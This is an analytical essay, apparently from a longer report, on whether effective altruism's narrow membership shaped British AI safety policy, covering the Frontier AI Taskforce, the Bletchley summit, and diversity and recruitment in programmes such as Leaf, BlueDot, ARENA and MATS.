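Suppose £100 million could either lower the risk of a disaster that would kill a million people by one in 10,000, or stop employers' software from wrongly dismissing 20,000 workers. The first option would save 100 lives on average. An AI researcher may be the best person to estimate the one in 10,000, but she has no special right to decide how many wrongful dismissals matter as much as an average of 100 lives saved from a disaster that will probably never happen. Voters and the people they elect have to make that decision.

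The movement's ideological narrowness therefore matters more here than its social narrowness. A longtermist would count future generations in favour of the first option, which would then win easily. Most voters have never considered whether to count future generations in this way.

### Gebru's charge, part by part

Timnit Gebru made the best-known version of the charge in December 2022, a month after FTX collapsed. *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (Gebru, 2022) called the movement an "overwhelmingly white male group" based largely in Oxford and Silicon Valley, with "alarming levels of influence". She wrote that its ideology was driving the AI research agenda and creating a race to spread harmful systems in the name of safety.

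This is exaggerated as a description of the members. About 69% of respondents to the 2024 EA Survey were men and 75% were White, so White men were a small majority, about 52%, if the men were no more likely to be White than the women.

Only 16% of respondents lived in Britain in 2019, so the members were not mostly in Oxford either. Gebru's account of where the movement is based fits its institutions and money better than its members. The movement's first charities started in Oxford, and its largest long-term donor, Dustin Moskovitz, made his fortune as a co-founder of Facebook.

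Her claim about the research agenda is true of AI safety, where effective altruists paid for much of the early work. It is hard to defend for AI as a whole, since safety papers made up about 3% of the conference papers in Silva's count for 2020 to 2025. One fact supports the claim about a race. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, though OpenAI might well have found the money elsewhere.

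### Who was on the taskforce

Events in Britain in the autumn of 2023 tested the charge that a narrow group had too much say over AI policy. Rishi Sunak's government had put £100 million into the taskforce that later became AISI. When its chair, Ian Hogarth, arrived in June, the department that housed it had about 1,500 civil servants and one researcher with experience of the most advanced AI (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023). The researcher had interrupted his doctorate to join.

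By September the taskforce had an advisory board of seven. Three worked in national security, including the director of GCHQ. The others were a family doctor who chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, the technology investor Matt Clifford, and two AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI. Yarin Gal of Oxford became research director, and David Krueger, then at Cambridge, helped plan the research. The AI Security Institute still advertises on its website the recruitment of "top professors from Cambridge and Oxford".

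The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit, examined four of these people for Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*. Its findings about two of them, Clifford and Bengio, mainly concern Google. The DeepMind co-founders Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman had invested in Clifford's company, and Google had given Bengio's institute about $10 million since 2016.

The other two had ties to effective altruism. Krueger had mentored for 80,000 Hours, helped Bengio's institute get a $2.4 million grant from Open Philanthropy, and received about $2.3 million from EA bodies. The article doesn't say what this money was for, but academics' grants usually pay for students and equipment. Christiano was advising Open Philanthropy, and living with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, when it made the $30 million grant to OpenAI, where Christiano worked. By 2023 Karnofsky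 was advising Christiano's research centre, which had become one of the taskforce's partners.

The taskforce said its appointments would follow the department's normal policy on conflicts of interest, but the department did not answer when The Citizens asked what that meant in practice.

However, nothing in the article concerns anyone's school, degree or parents, and neither man fits the Oxbridge route. Krueger had studied under Bengio before coming to Cambridge as an academic, and Christiano made his career in American organisations. Krueger also later asked AI safety researchers why they avoided the usual scientific venues, so an EA grant had not made him uncritical of the field.

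Jade Leung is a closer fit. She had written an Oxford doctorate on AI governance before joining OpenAI, and the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced her recruitment on 30 October. The same announcement named Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team and was to work on AI's effects on society.

### The letter from outside the summit

On the same day, two days before the government's AI Safety Summit opened at Bletchley Park, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter. Connected by Data, which campaigns for a public say over data and AI, organised it with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the federation of British unions. Amnesty International, Liberty and Mozilla signed, as did union federations with tens of millions of members.

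Cantwell-Corn (2023), in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*, quotes the letter at length. The signatories objected that the summit had marginalised the "communities and workers most affected by AI" while companies helped to write the rules for their own products. Their examples of existing harm included algorithms that sack people, lenders who judge applicants by postcode, and discredited crime-prediction software. They wanted people exposed to these harms to have an equal say at the summit and afterwards.

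Verdict reported that Clifford, who was also Sunak's representative for the summit, had said only 100 people could come because the venue was small. The size of the venue does not explain why those particular people were invited.

The UK government's summary of the first day's discussions, *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), lists civil society and academia among the participants. Sunak defended the focus on extreme risks. According to Computer Weekly, he said they were "not a risk that people need to be losing sleep over right now", but that the consequences would be incredibly serious if they came about.

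The signatories' strongest evidence may be that the government dismissed eight independent experts without announcing it, as reported in The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*. The experts had once been in line to hold public bodies to account for their use of algorithms, and a small venue could not excuse their dismissal. However, present-day harms were not missing altogether from the summit, since harm to society was one of the four subjects the taskforce chose for its demonstrations there.

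In their press release, the organisers blame big technology companies and the ministers who listened to them, and don't mention effective altruism, Oxford or Cambridge. The TUC's Kate Bell came nearest to raising class when she complained that "working people have yet to be given a seat at the table", but she meant people's present jobs and their lack of a voice, not advisers' family backgrounds.

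The online magazine Spiked (2023) attacked the movement itself that December, announcing that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It took its account of the movement's beliefs from Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, who group effective altruism with six other creeds, including transhumanism, under the label TESCREAL.

### How the warning reached Downing Street

Byline Times also pointed readers to a Politico story on the influence of "Silicon Valley doomers" over Sunak's AI agenda. A later New Statesman investigation, *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026), makes the route look more ordinary. It draws on dozens of interviews, most of them anonymous.

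In Dunn's account, the important go-between was Henry de Zoete, who had worked on the Vote Leave campaign and, in Silicon Valley, with Sam Altman, now the head of OpenAI. De Zoete joined Downing Street in 2022. He told the head of the civil service that executives from OpenAI and Anthropic had warned the White House that they did not fully understand their own models, and he arranged for the British government to hear the same briefing. In early 2023 Altman played Sunak a convincing fake of his own voice.

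No student group appears in this account. Effective altruism may still have played an indirect part, because it had helped to staff and fund the companies that gave the warning. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, cites Time magazine's finding of deep EA ties among Anthropic's early staff and funders. But ministers were listening to the heads of companies, and might well have done so without those ties.

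The companies also disagreed. A former official told Dunn that Nick Clegg, then Meta's chief lobbyist, complained that all the talk of safety was putting people off AI. This counts against the suspicion, which Byline Times shared, that the industry as a whole promoted fears of AI catastrophe to distract from its current conduct.

Even if effective altruists captured British policy in 2023, they got very little law out of it, and the government's focus on catastrophic risk did not last long. In November 2024 Hassabis told Keir Starmer's new cabinet how AI could raise growth and make the state more productive. The 2025 spending review gave AI £2 billion in new money, twenty times what Sunak had put into the taskforce. AISI survived, but Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026) that it has no legal power to make companies hand over their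 models for testing.

The small circle that kept its influence was made up of Downing Street advisers and technology executives. Clifford advised both Sunak and Starmer. One adviser told Dunn that the government's AI enthusiasts were "a higher calibre of official" than the average civil servant because they were more deeply motivated. Cremer criticised a similar preference for committed people in effective altruism.

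### What the defenders reply

One defence is that few people in 2023 could do the work. The taskforce said its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join the government, since it could not match the companies' pay. This is a good answer to complaints about who tested the models, but not to complaints about who chose the subjects, because a union official can say which uses of AI are putting her members out of work without knowing how to train a model.

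Defenders can also point to the members who had no known link to the movement. Byline Times's evidence closely ties only one of the seven advisers, Christiano, to it. The taskforce's 11 partner organisations included four AI safety groups (ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research), as well as the research institute RAND, a cybersecurity firm, and a non-profit that involves the public in decisions about technology. But counting seats can mislead, because only two of the seven advisers were AI researchers, and the other five may have deferred to them on technical questions.

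British policy advice is also socially narrow in general. A third of special advisers went to Oxford or Cambridge, and 31 prime ministers went to Oxford. Replacing the taskforce's members with ordinary Westminster advisers would probably have changed the opinions represented more than the educational backgrounds. This counters the claim that effective altruists were unusually privileged, but it gives people excluded from both groups no reason to be satisfied.

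The last reply is that being linked to a movement does not make someone's advice wrong. A test of whether a model helps people build weapons gives the same result whoever paid for the tester's doctorate. Ties like Christiano's justify disclosure and a second opinion from someone without them. Later events have also supported the choice of subject. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing after reports of AI agents hacking governments, judge that founding AISI looks shrewder every day, and credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release.

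The signatories could accept all of that and still object. A government can pick the right subject through an unfair process, but the same process may lead it to pick the wrong one next time.

### The attacks of 2026

The loudest critics of effective altruism in 2026 were in the Trump administration, and their campaign against it had begun to take shape the year before. In November 2025, the president's adviser David Sacks accused Open Philanthropy of buying a global publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI (Fortune, 2025). As evidence he cited polling in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in so many ways that the gap is very weak evidence of the effect of one charity's money.

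In September 2026, after several heads of AI companies called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". Its under secretary Emil Michael called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian", and Trump called the danger a hoax. The administration argues that acting on the movement's worries would let China get ahead.

Gebru and Trump's officials both object to a small, well-funded group having too much influence, though Gebru accused effective altruists of speeding up a dangerous race and the officials accuse them of slowing down a necessary one. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reports that opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider anxiety about AI, and that its young, male, White and highly educated membership makes it easy to caricature as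 elitist. Social narrowness can therefore damage AI safety politically even if it doesn't harm the research.

The caricature has persuaded few people to stop worrying. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. A group can be quite unlike the public and still share its fears, although an American poll from 2026 does not show what British voters wanted in 2023.

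The American left also attacks the movement, mostly over money. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) accuses effective altruists of giving more and more to one another. Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's rich took up the movement because it justified their power. Some people who want AI development to stop object for a different reason, as Williams (2026) does in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*.

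British critics seem to have largely stopped raising class and university, if they ever did much. Dunn's long article is about American companies' power over the British state and never mentions effective altruism. Two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2026), in *Expert Comment*, also criticise the companies and ask what these owe the public that funds them. The nearest thing to a complaint about narrowness appeared in Imperial College's student newspaper, where Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, observed that almost all the privileged voices in the debate belong to physicists, computer scientists, entrepreneurs, venture capitalists and analytic philosophers, a point about subjects and professions rather than class or university.

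Upbringing comes up mainly as biographical detail. A PoliticsHome article on technology insiders who advise British politicians mentions that one of them, a former head of communications at Google DeepMind who now sits on the Treasury's board, is the son of a Malaysian nurse who came to work for the NHS. AISI's leadership is similarly mixed. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) signed their November *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the institute's directors. One had come from Vote Leave and Sunak's Downing Street, and the other had entered the civil service through its internship for students from poorer homes.

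## What was done to bring in people from other backgrounds?

The internship that took Burnikell into the civil service selected students by social class. The effective altruism movement appears never to have run a similar scheme in Britain. It made many other efforts to bring in people from different backgrounds, mostly women and people from ethnic minorities, but seldom found out whether they worked.

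Julia Wise's *History of diversity efforts and trends in EA* (2025) is the fullest record of these attempts. It lists a decade of projects so that anyone planning a new one can see what others have tried. Wise took part in many of them. In 2015 she became the contact person for problems at CEA's conferences, a job that grew into CEA's community health team. She doesn't claim that the movement did everything right, and she expects that she has missed some projects.

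### Committees and conference meetups

People at CEA were already discussing the shortage of women between 2011 and 2014. In 2016 the student groups in Oxford and Cambridge both had diversity committees. Wise says only that such committees "come and go over time", which is natural when students leave after three or four years. There seems to be no record of what these two recommended or whether the membership changed. EA Cambridge also wrote guidelines on how members should behave, though its organisers admit in *What We Do* that guidelines alone are unlikely to ensure that no one feels unwelcome.

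From about 2018, effective-altruism conferences had meetups for women and non-binary people, for people of colour, and for people who grew up poor or were the first in their family to go to university. These could make newcomers feel less alone, but only if they had already heard of the movement, applied for a ticket and paid to travel there. The Centre for Effective Altruism offered travel money to many people in 2022, including some on low incomes in rich countries, but cut it back after FTX collapsed.

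Between 2021 and 2023, Open Philanthropy also funded scholarships for international students with places on top undergraduate courses in the United States or Britain. These may have brought more nationalities to universities where the movement already recruited, but they were not open to British students at British universities, whatever their background.

### Mentoring for women

A discussion at one of the meetups, among women and non-binary people at EA Global, led Kathryn Mecrow-Flynn and Catherine Low to found a mentoring organisation in 2019, now called Magnify Mentoring. It pairs women, non-binary people and trans people with someone further on in a career, and the two usually talk once a month for six months. Mecrow-Flynn reported in *WANBAM* (2021), titled with the organisation's original name, that it had matched more than 300 people since late 2019, about 40% of them people of colour.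 It had one full-time employee and had raised $182,000, or roughly $600 for each person mentored. For comparison, the guess used above for a single campus organiser was $200,000 a year.

Some of those 300 did well. Two won early-career funding from Open Philanthropy, and another got an internship in the British civil service. One, who had won a grant for a master's degree with Magnify's support, estimated a 70% chance of dropping out without the money. But Magnify chose which successes to report, and the accounts are in the mentees' own words.

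The later figures are more systematic and less favourable. In *Magnify Mentoring* (2025), Mecrow-Flynn counts 203 mentees from 51 countries in 2024–25. Among those who answered a survey, 24 had changed their plans and ten had moved faster on a path they had already chosen. That is at most 34 people, or 17% of all mentees, though some who didn't answer may also have changed plans. Magnify has no comparison group and doesn't say how many of its mentees were British or worked on AI.

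Claire Short, a former research fellow at MATS, set up Athena for women who wanted to do technical research on AI alignment. Its first round, in early 2024, had 13 fellows and 12 mentors, and consisted of a week in Oxford followed by two months of remote work. Short reported on Athena's fundraising page that some fellows had gone on to MATS and similar programmes.

Neel Nanda asked her there how much of this Athena had caused, since people who got into MATS might have got in anyway. Short replied that the feedback was positive but that she hadn't asked about this directly. The closest question she had asked was whether Athena would offer advantages fellows couldn't find elsewhere, and ten of the 12 who answered said yes. The question is in the future tense, so they may well have answered before the programme had done anything for them.

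A proper test would take 26 suitable applicants, admit half by lot and follow both groups. But if six of the 13 fellows and three of the 13 others found research jobs, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in Athena's favour about one time in five. One round is too small to show much, so results from several would have to be combined.

In the comments on Athena's announcement, one reader thought the studies it cited on the benefits of diversity were weak, and would rather it had just said that some women prefer programmes for women. Another argued more simply that AI safety needs everyone it can get, so it matters if many capable people feel unwelcome. That argument doesn't depend on mixed teams doing better research, a claim that studies of teams support only weakly. Short had no grant for a second round when she appealed for money, but the scheme outlasted its first year,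 and *AI Alignment Mentorship Program for Women (Fall 2025)* advertised a ten-week version.

### Poorer students and school pupils

Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to compare the world's problems using philosophy and economics, made class an explicit ground for admission to a four-day student workshop in June 2023. *Open Student Workshop on Global Priorities Research (OSW-GPR)*, the organisers' announcement, opened it to groups under-represented in the field, including first-generation students and people from economically disadvantaged communities. The announcement also said that 23 students had attended the first workshop in June 2022. A partner organisation, Effective Ventures, covered travel and accommodation in Oxford for the 2023 workshop. The offer also included meals and visa costs, and the institute said that more money might be available for anyone who still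 couldn't afford to come.

This offer was well designed, but it reached people late in their education. Many of the applicants the institute expected were graduate students in economics or philosophy, who had already got through the school exams, university admissions and first degree, where much of the selection by class happens. There are no published figures on how many participants came from poorer homes or what they did next.

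Leaf, a nonprofit that introduces 16- to 18-year-olds to effective altruism and to problems such as AI risk, is the closest thing to a British scheme for school pupils. Its first residential course, in 2021, drew about 70 applications after the organisers wrote to some 200 schools, and all 16 pupils offered places attended. Applications rose to 174 in 2022 and to 755 in 2023, when there were about 50 places.

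According to Leaf's 2023 announcement, 66% of its 2022 participants chose an ethnicity other than White, compared with 24% of effective altruists, and 46% were female. Recruiting people while they are still at school is also sensible, because women begin to leave technology-related fields almost as soon as they finish school, as Euronews (2026) reported from an analysis of four million LinkedIn profiles.

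Class is harder to judge, because Leaf seems never to have published its pupils' family incomes or the types of school they attended. Of the same intake, 36% had the top grade in every subject at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, compared with 0.6% of pupils nationally. Pupils from better-off homes do better in these exams on average, so choosing pupils with such high grades probably favours them. The residential was free, but it was open to private-school pupils. One of these pupils, from the boarding school Sherborne Girls, described her eight days at Lady Margaret Hall, Oxford, in *SG in the Summer*.

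The Brilliant Club, a British charity that helps pupils reach competitive universities, accepts only non-selective state schools, and at least 55% of the pupils a school enters must meet its criteria. Leaf, which was looking for exceptional teenagers wherever they were, never promised to do this.

Leaf tested its results more rigorously than any other scheme here. Three months after the course, Jamie Harris, who ran Leaf, compared the pupils accepted in 2023 with those who had narrowly missed a place. The two groups should have been about equally able and keen, so any difference between them is fairly good evidence of the course's effect. He found some positive changes, but fewer than he had hoped given the expense. In Leaf's *Lessons from two years of talent search pilots*, he estimated the value for money at about a third of the previous year's and said he had stopped planning residentials.

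Online courses replaced the earlier programmes. One of these, Leaf's *Dilemmas and dangers in AI*, warned applicants that most successful candidates would have, or expect, a high proportion of top grades. The early 2024 round had 1,563 applications and cost about £250 for each pupil who finished at the highest level. Harris expected that within the year more students at or on course for top universities would have spent ten hours on these ideas through Leaf than through all of Britain's university effective-altruism groups combined.

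According to Leaf (2026), it chose 368 teenagers from 3,901 applicants last winter, and 42% of families used its free places. This is the best evidence that any of these schemes reached poorer pupils, but it is loose, because the free places were for families who said they needed them and the pupils came from more than 30 countries. At the end of the five-week course, pupils rated its effect on their career plans at 5.1 out of 10 on average, with no comparison group this time. A flyer Leaf sent to a Dorset school for its next courses promised "Oxbridge and Ivy student mentors".

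### Changes to hiring

According to Wise, EA organisations reworded job adverts to sound less masculine and posted them on sites for under-represented groups. They asked staff to suggest candidates from those groups, then wrote to the people they suggested. They also relied more on trial tasks, short pieces of work similar to the job itself, so that applicants without a famous degree could show what they could do. Critics of the movement's hiring had complained, though, that unpaid trial tasks take hours that some applicants can't spare.

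Anonymous first rounds were one of the least successful measures. Several organisations told Wise that hiding names didn't seem to bring more people from under-represented backgrounds into the pool. This may be because the narrowing took place before anyone applied. Hiding names corrects unfair marking, but makes no difference if the marking was already fair. In a hypothetical round with 200 applicants, 20 of them from ethnic minorities, where one applicant in ten goes through, fair marking would put through two of the 20 and 18 of the rest, whether or not names were hidden.

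Wise adds that research on anonymous applications is mixed. In some settings, reviewers favour women and minorities when they can identify them, so hiding names removes that advantage. She still likes anonymity in the first round, because staff at these organisations often know some of the applicants, and she finds it easier to mark a task neutrally when she doesn't know whose it is. That is a good reason to hide names even if the sex ratio stays the same, since it reduces the advantage that friends of staff have over strangers.

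Some organisations kept job searches open until they had good candidates from under-represented groups. One stopped doing this because posts stayed empty for a long time and its programmes struggled without enough staff. A small charity with six posts, one of them vacant, is short of a sixth of its staff until it fills the post.

As Wise understands it, a British employer can't use race or sex to make the final choice, except perhaps between two equally good candidates, but EA organisations tend to say that their first choice was clearly better than their second. British equality law does not protect class in the same way, so an employer could do more for working-class applicants than for women, though nothing in Wise's history suggests that any tried.

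Some organisations ended up with more diverse staff, though not necessarily at the top, and Wise heard mixed opinions about the effects. She gives no numbers, so it's impossible to tell which practice helped. Introductions may have, because they give applicants someone to vouch for them, which an employer's friends already have. Magnify Mentoring says that employers often ask it to recommend people from under-represented backgrounds, and by 2021 some of those people had won competitive jobs.

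Wise also interviewed women who had worked at or turned down jobs at four organisations with especially uniform staff. They disliked being mistaken for visitors or administrative staff, and they found it insulting to hear that they had been invited because of their demographics. In most cases she couldn't tell whether the interviews led to useful changes.

### Are the newest members more mixed?

In the 2024 EA Survey, recent joiners were more mixed by sex and ethnicity than people who had joined the movement earlier. This may not be due to these efforts, since women's share of all respondents fell from 29.3% in 2022 to 26.3% in 2024. The number of women who answered fell by 47%, from 950 to 504, and the number of men by 39%. The 2022 figure may have been unusually high, since women were 26.5% of respondents in 2020.

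Both patterns can appear without any change in recruitment. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* gives an example. Suppose 50 women and 50 men join in each of three years, and every year after that ten women and five men from each group drop out. A survey at the end of the third year finds this:

| Year of joining | Women remaining | Men remaining | Women's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 30 | 40 | 43% |
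| 2019 | 40 | 45 | 47% |
| 2020 | 50 | 50 | 50% |

The newest members look the most evenly split between women and men, although the movement recruited equal numbers of each throughout. If nobody joined in 2021 and people kept leaving at the same rate as before, women's share of the movement would fall from 47% to 43%.

Sleegers and Moss tested whether women leave faster than men. If so, the people who joined in 2019, for example, should include a larger share of men in the 2022 survey than in the 2020 one. They found no consistent or significant difference, but the numbers joining in any one year are small, so they could have missed a modest difference in drop-out.

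Wise largely avoids the problem of drop-out by comparing only the newest members, who had been in the movement for about a year or less. Those in 2024 were more mixed by gender than those in 2022, which suggests that recruitment changed, or that different newcomers answered the surveys. More women may have joined, or fewer men, and Wise notes that the balance may not last if women are less likely to stay.

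The best British evidence suggests that women were less likely than men to keep coming to effective-altruist events. *Are men more likely to attend EA London events?* counts attendance at the London group from June 2016 to March 2018, guessing sex mostly from names. Of the 601 women who came at least once, 20% came again, compared with 31% of the 681 men. Women made up half of those who came to a single event and 28% of those who came to four or more.

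Pub evenings were part of the trouble. In London they were typically about 70% male, and a Cambridge organiser said at least two women who were deeply involved there didn't feel comfortable at them. But London's picnics, hikes and Disney films had a similar ratio, so the pub can't be the whole explanation. The share of women at a woman's first event also made little difference. It averaged 49% for women who never returned and 45% for those who did.

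One reader drew the opposite conclusion to the organisers, arguing that if men were more likely to come back and no harder to attract, the group should put more effort into attracting men. Someone else replied that this would lose a lot of talent, and that a group that becomes very male may find it hard to change back. The first reader also treated the return rate as fixed, although that was what the group could improve.

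London's losses are compatible with the survey finding none, because someone who goes to one talk and never returns is unlikely to fill in a questionnaire for effective altruists. Much of the loss therefore happens before the survey can measure it.

### Why class came last

No group appears to have counted attendance by class in this way. Organisers can judge sex by sight or guess it from a list of names, but they would have to ask about parents' jobs. Even ethnicity got less attention than sex in some places, because there was hardly anyone to ask. The four organisations where Wise did her interviews had about three people of colour between them. When some groups began encouraging a wider range of applicants in 2020, they mentioned socio-economic status at the end of a long list. Magnify ran a pilot for under-represented people, including those from poorer households, in 2023 and opened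 another such round in 2025.

Political outlook got even less attention. A self-described centre-right reader of the 2022 survey pointed out that the movement worked at balancing the sexes and recruiting people who weren't White, but seemed untroubled that 77% of respondents were on the left and 3% on the right. Another reader doubted that the usual explanation for the shortage of conservatives, that they care more about their own family and nation, could apply to AI safety, because an AI catastrophe would harm their family and nation too.

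The plainest complaint about class came from a man commenting on Wise's history. He was White and straight, his family wasn't especially rich, and he was the first in it to go to university. He wrote that effective altruism was "the only place in the entire world I have been" where people considered him diverse. He knew this because the conferences had a meetup for people like him. Some effective altruists had also told him that the after-school programme he ran was a waste of time because it wasn't for the highest achievers.

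A reader called Larks answered that this was weak evidence of any wish to exclude people, because the movement exists to prioritise some projects over others and judging a programme to be of little value doesn't insult its pupils. That is a fair point about motives, but a programme that looks for the highest achievers will tend to pass over these pupils whatever its organisers intend.

Another commenter thought the movement's diversity projects were better than most he had seen elsewhere, but shared the first man's frustration with its career advice. He said the advice usually didn't cover how to manage without mentors, credentials or savings, or with a family to support. He had thought of writing about these problems, but decided they would need more than one article.

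## Do open courses, competitive fellowships and government hiring admit a wider group?

The early stages admit a wider group. Anybody with an internet connection can apply for a free course, and some London fellowships now pay their fellows, so people without savings can take part. The later stages are narrower, because many of those who win places already have a doctorate, a job in AI safety or a referee who works in it. ARENA and MATS, the two programmes with the most detailed figures, report on sex and education but not on parents' jobs or type of school, so any estimate of the effect on class is a guess.

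### Free courses online

BlueDot Impact grew out of Cambridge reading groups, but students no longer need to be near Cambridge to join a group. Its courses are free and take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time. Spread over eight weeks, that is three to five hours a week, about the same as the Cambridge course required in 2021. BlueDot Impact also offers a 90-minute course for complete beginners.

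BlueDot Impact had 400 people on its first course in 2022. It trained 900 in 2023 and 3,500 in 2024, and its total passed 10,000 in 2026. These figures are worldwide, so they don't show how many people were British or how many had been to a famous university.

In March 2025, BlueDot accepted 28% of applicants to its alignment course and 47% of applicants to its governance course. It isn't clear that this selection helps much. BlueDot Impact's *Getting good people retrospective (AI Alignment March 2024)* compares staff ratings of applicants with how they later did. Discussion leaders singled out 11% of the people BlueDot had rated "strong yes" and 5% of the others, so the ratings were somewhat informative, but they didn't predict whose project would succeed.

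Many people also drop out. Jones (2024) reported in *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* that 67% of participants attended the eighth session and 50% completed a project. BlueDot has since started running courses monthly, and the completion rate may have changed.

BlueDot says that 25% of its graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it doesn't explain how it counts them. The figure can't apply to everyone it has trained, because a quarter of its 10,000 trainees would be 2,500, and BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety* puts the number now working to make AI go well in the hundreds. The 25% may cover only people who finished a recent course, or it may rely on a broad definition of an impactful role. If "hundreds" means about 500, the share is nearer 5%, which would still be good for a free 30-hour course, though some of the 500 were surely on their way into the field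 already.

BlueDot also makes grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave a job and move into the field. Even the smallest, about £15,000, would have supported either of the two graduates in the earlier example for a year.

### Five weeks in a London office

Technical people often take ARENA next, a five-week course in machine learning for AI safety held at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office. ARENA arranges accommodation. Applicants take a coding test and then an interview.

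ARENA had about 370 applications for its January 2026 course and 571 for its May course. It reports 30 offers for the May course in one place and 35 in another, but 35 fits better because eight people dropped out before the start and 27 began. With 35 offers, the acceptance rate was about 6%, compared with about 9% in January.

As the competition got harder, the intake became more academic. Seven of January's 29 participants had a doctorate or were working on one, compared with 12 of May's 26. Seven people in January had worked as software engineers for at least a year, but only four in May. Eight of the May group were already doing AI safety work or had just come from another fellowship. Six had arranged full-time jobs in the field before the course began. ARENA credits itself with only two new hiring processes in that round.

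In other ways the May group was quite varied. Its members came from Britain, the rest of Europe, North America, India and Argentina, and their subjects included epidemiology, neuroscience and particle physics. Seven were women. Over the last three courses, 23 of the 82 participants were women, or 28%, almost the same as the 26% in the 2024 EA Survey. The number of women rose from six to ten and then fell to seven, but with so few people in each round these changes are probably due to chance.

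ARENA advertises in what it calls "relatively narrow channels", mainly the 80,000 Hours job board, AI safety message groups and its own mailing list, because it wants people who already know something about the subject. Someone who has never come across 80,000 Hours is therefore unlikely to hear of the course. Its selectors look first for people likely to go into AI safety rather than AI development generally, because the same skills would help someone build more powerful models and a charity has paid for the training. According to Transformer, a tight circle of donors aligned with effective altruism funds both ARENA and MATS.

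The shared office also brings together people interested in AI safety in London, as the student groups did in Cambridge. ARENA's participants rated being there at 9.4 out of 10, and many said they learnt most about the field over lunch and dinner. For some of January's participants, it was the first place where they hadn't felt alone in their interest in AI safety.

### Longer fellowships

LASR Labs runs research fellowships in the same building. In summer 2026 it paid participants £11,000, plus food and travel, to spend 13 weeks working on a paper with a supervisor. It tells applicants for its next round that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Pivotal, another research fellowship, also uses the office, while the ERA fellowship is in Cambridge.

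*Where do AI safety fellows go?* tracks more than 600 former fellows from these and similar programmes through their LinkedIn profiles. By its own estimate it covers a third to a half of all alumni, and people are less likely to list the less competitive fellowships on their profiles. The profiles don't show parents' occupations, but they usually list universities, so counting the Oxbridge graduates among the fellows would take little work.

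MATS is the largest of these fellowships and is based mostly in California. According to *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow*, most of the summer's fellows would be in Berkeley and some in London, where anyone who couldn't get an American visa could also go. By autumn MATS described the programme as based in both cities. Fellows can then apply for six more months of funding in either office, and about 80% succeed, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*.

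Transformer reported in 2025 that applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years and that admission was nearly as competitive as Harvard's, which is about 4%. MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2026, 126 of 2,203 applicants (5.7%) got offers, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* Much of the growth in applications came before summer 2024. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* gives 1,184 completed applications for that intake, and the number has roughly doubled since.

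These figures, and most of those that follow, come from unsigned analyses dated May 2026. MATS staff apparently prepared them for their own planning, partly with a language model. The analyses contain some minor errors, and they cover applicants from every country with no separate count for Britain.

### How MATS picks its fellows

MATS used a language model to remove the roughly 10% of summer 2026 applicants who clearly fell short, then to score the rest on their written materials. After this, 804 people advanced and could apply to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and two-thirds of those ranked got an offer.

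MATS gave research skills half the weight in scoring for its largest track, experimental research. It then multiplied the research score by 1 if the applicant's experience was directly relevant, by 0.85 if it was in a neighbouring area and by 0.6 if it was distant. If two applicants would each get 80 out of 100 on every part, the one with directly relevant experience keeps 80, while the one from a distant field drops to 64 (0.5 × 0.6 × 80 for research plus 0.5 × 80 for everything else). This rule works against MATS's stated aim of finding talent that traditional pipelines might overlook, although it may well be harder for a marine biologist to do good work on language models in twelve weeks.

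Applicants' opinions also counted. MATS asked them to put a list of AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors ranked 15.1% of the top-scoring fifth and 3.8% of the bottom fifth. The question's stated purpose was to find out whether people are working on AI safety "for the right reasons". The analysis doesn't give the reference order, but an organisation worried about loss of control presumably puts that risk near the top, so somebody who worries most about discrimination would score badly. This is close to the value-alignment test that Cremer objected to.

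The gap doesn't prove that the test itself kept people out, because applicants who know the field well tend to know the expected answer and are also likely to be better prepared. By contrast, the number of AI safety courses and programmes an applicant listed had almost no connection with being ranked, which is encouraging for people who haven't had time to take many.

Women did about as well as men. The table uses the figures in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* for applicants who gave their gender. "Passed" means that they got an offer or a place on the waiting list.

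| MATS intake | Women among applicants | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025 | 24% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Summer 2025 | 27% | 5.3% | 7.0% |
| Winter 2026 | 29% | 10.2% | 9.3% |
| Summer 2026 | 31% | 7.0% | 8.3% |

Across the four intakes, 7.8% of women and 8.2% of men passed. Selection seems to have left the sex ratio roughly unchanged. The ratio among applicants has moved steadily towards balance, while women's share of EA Survey respondents was falling. MATS also collected data on race, but most of the groups were too small to compare.

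### What hard competition rewards

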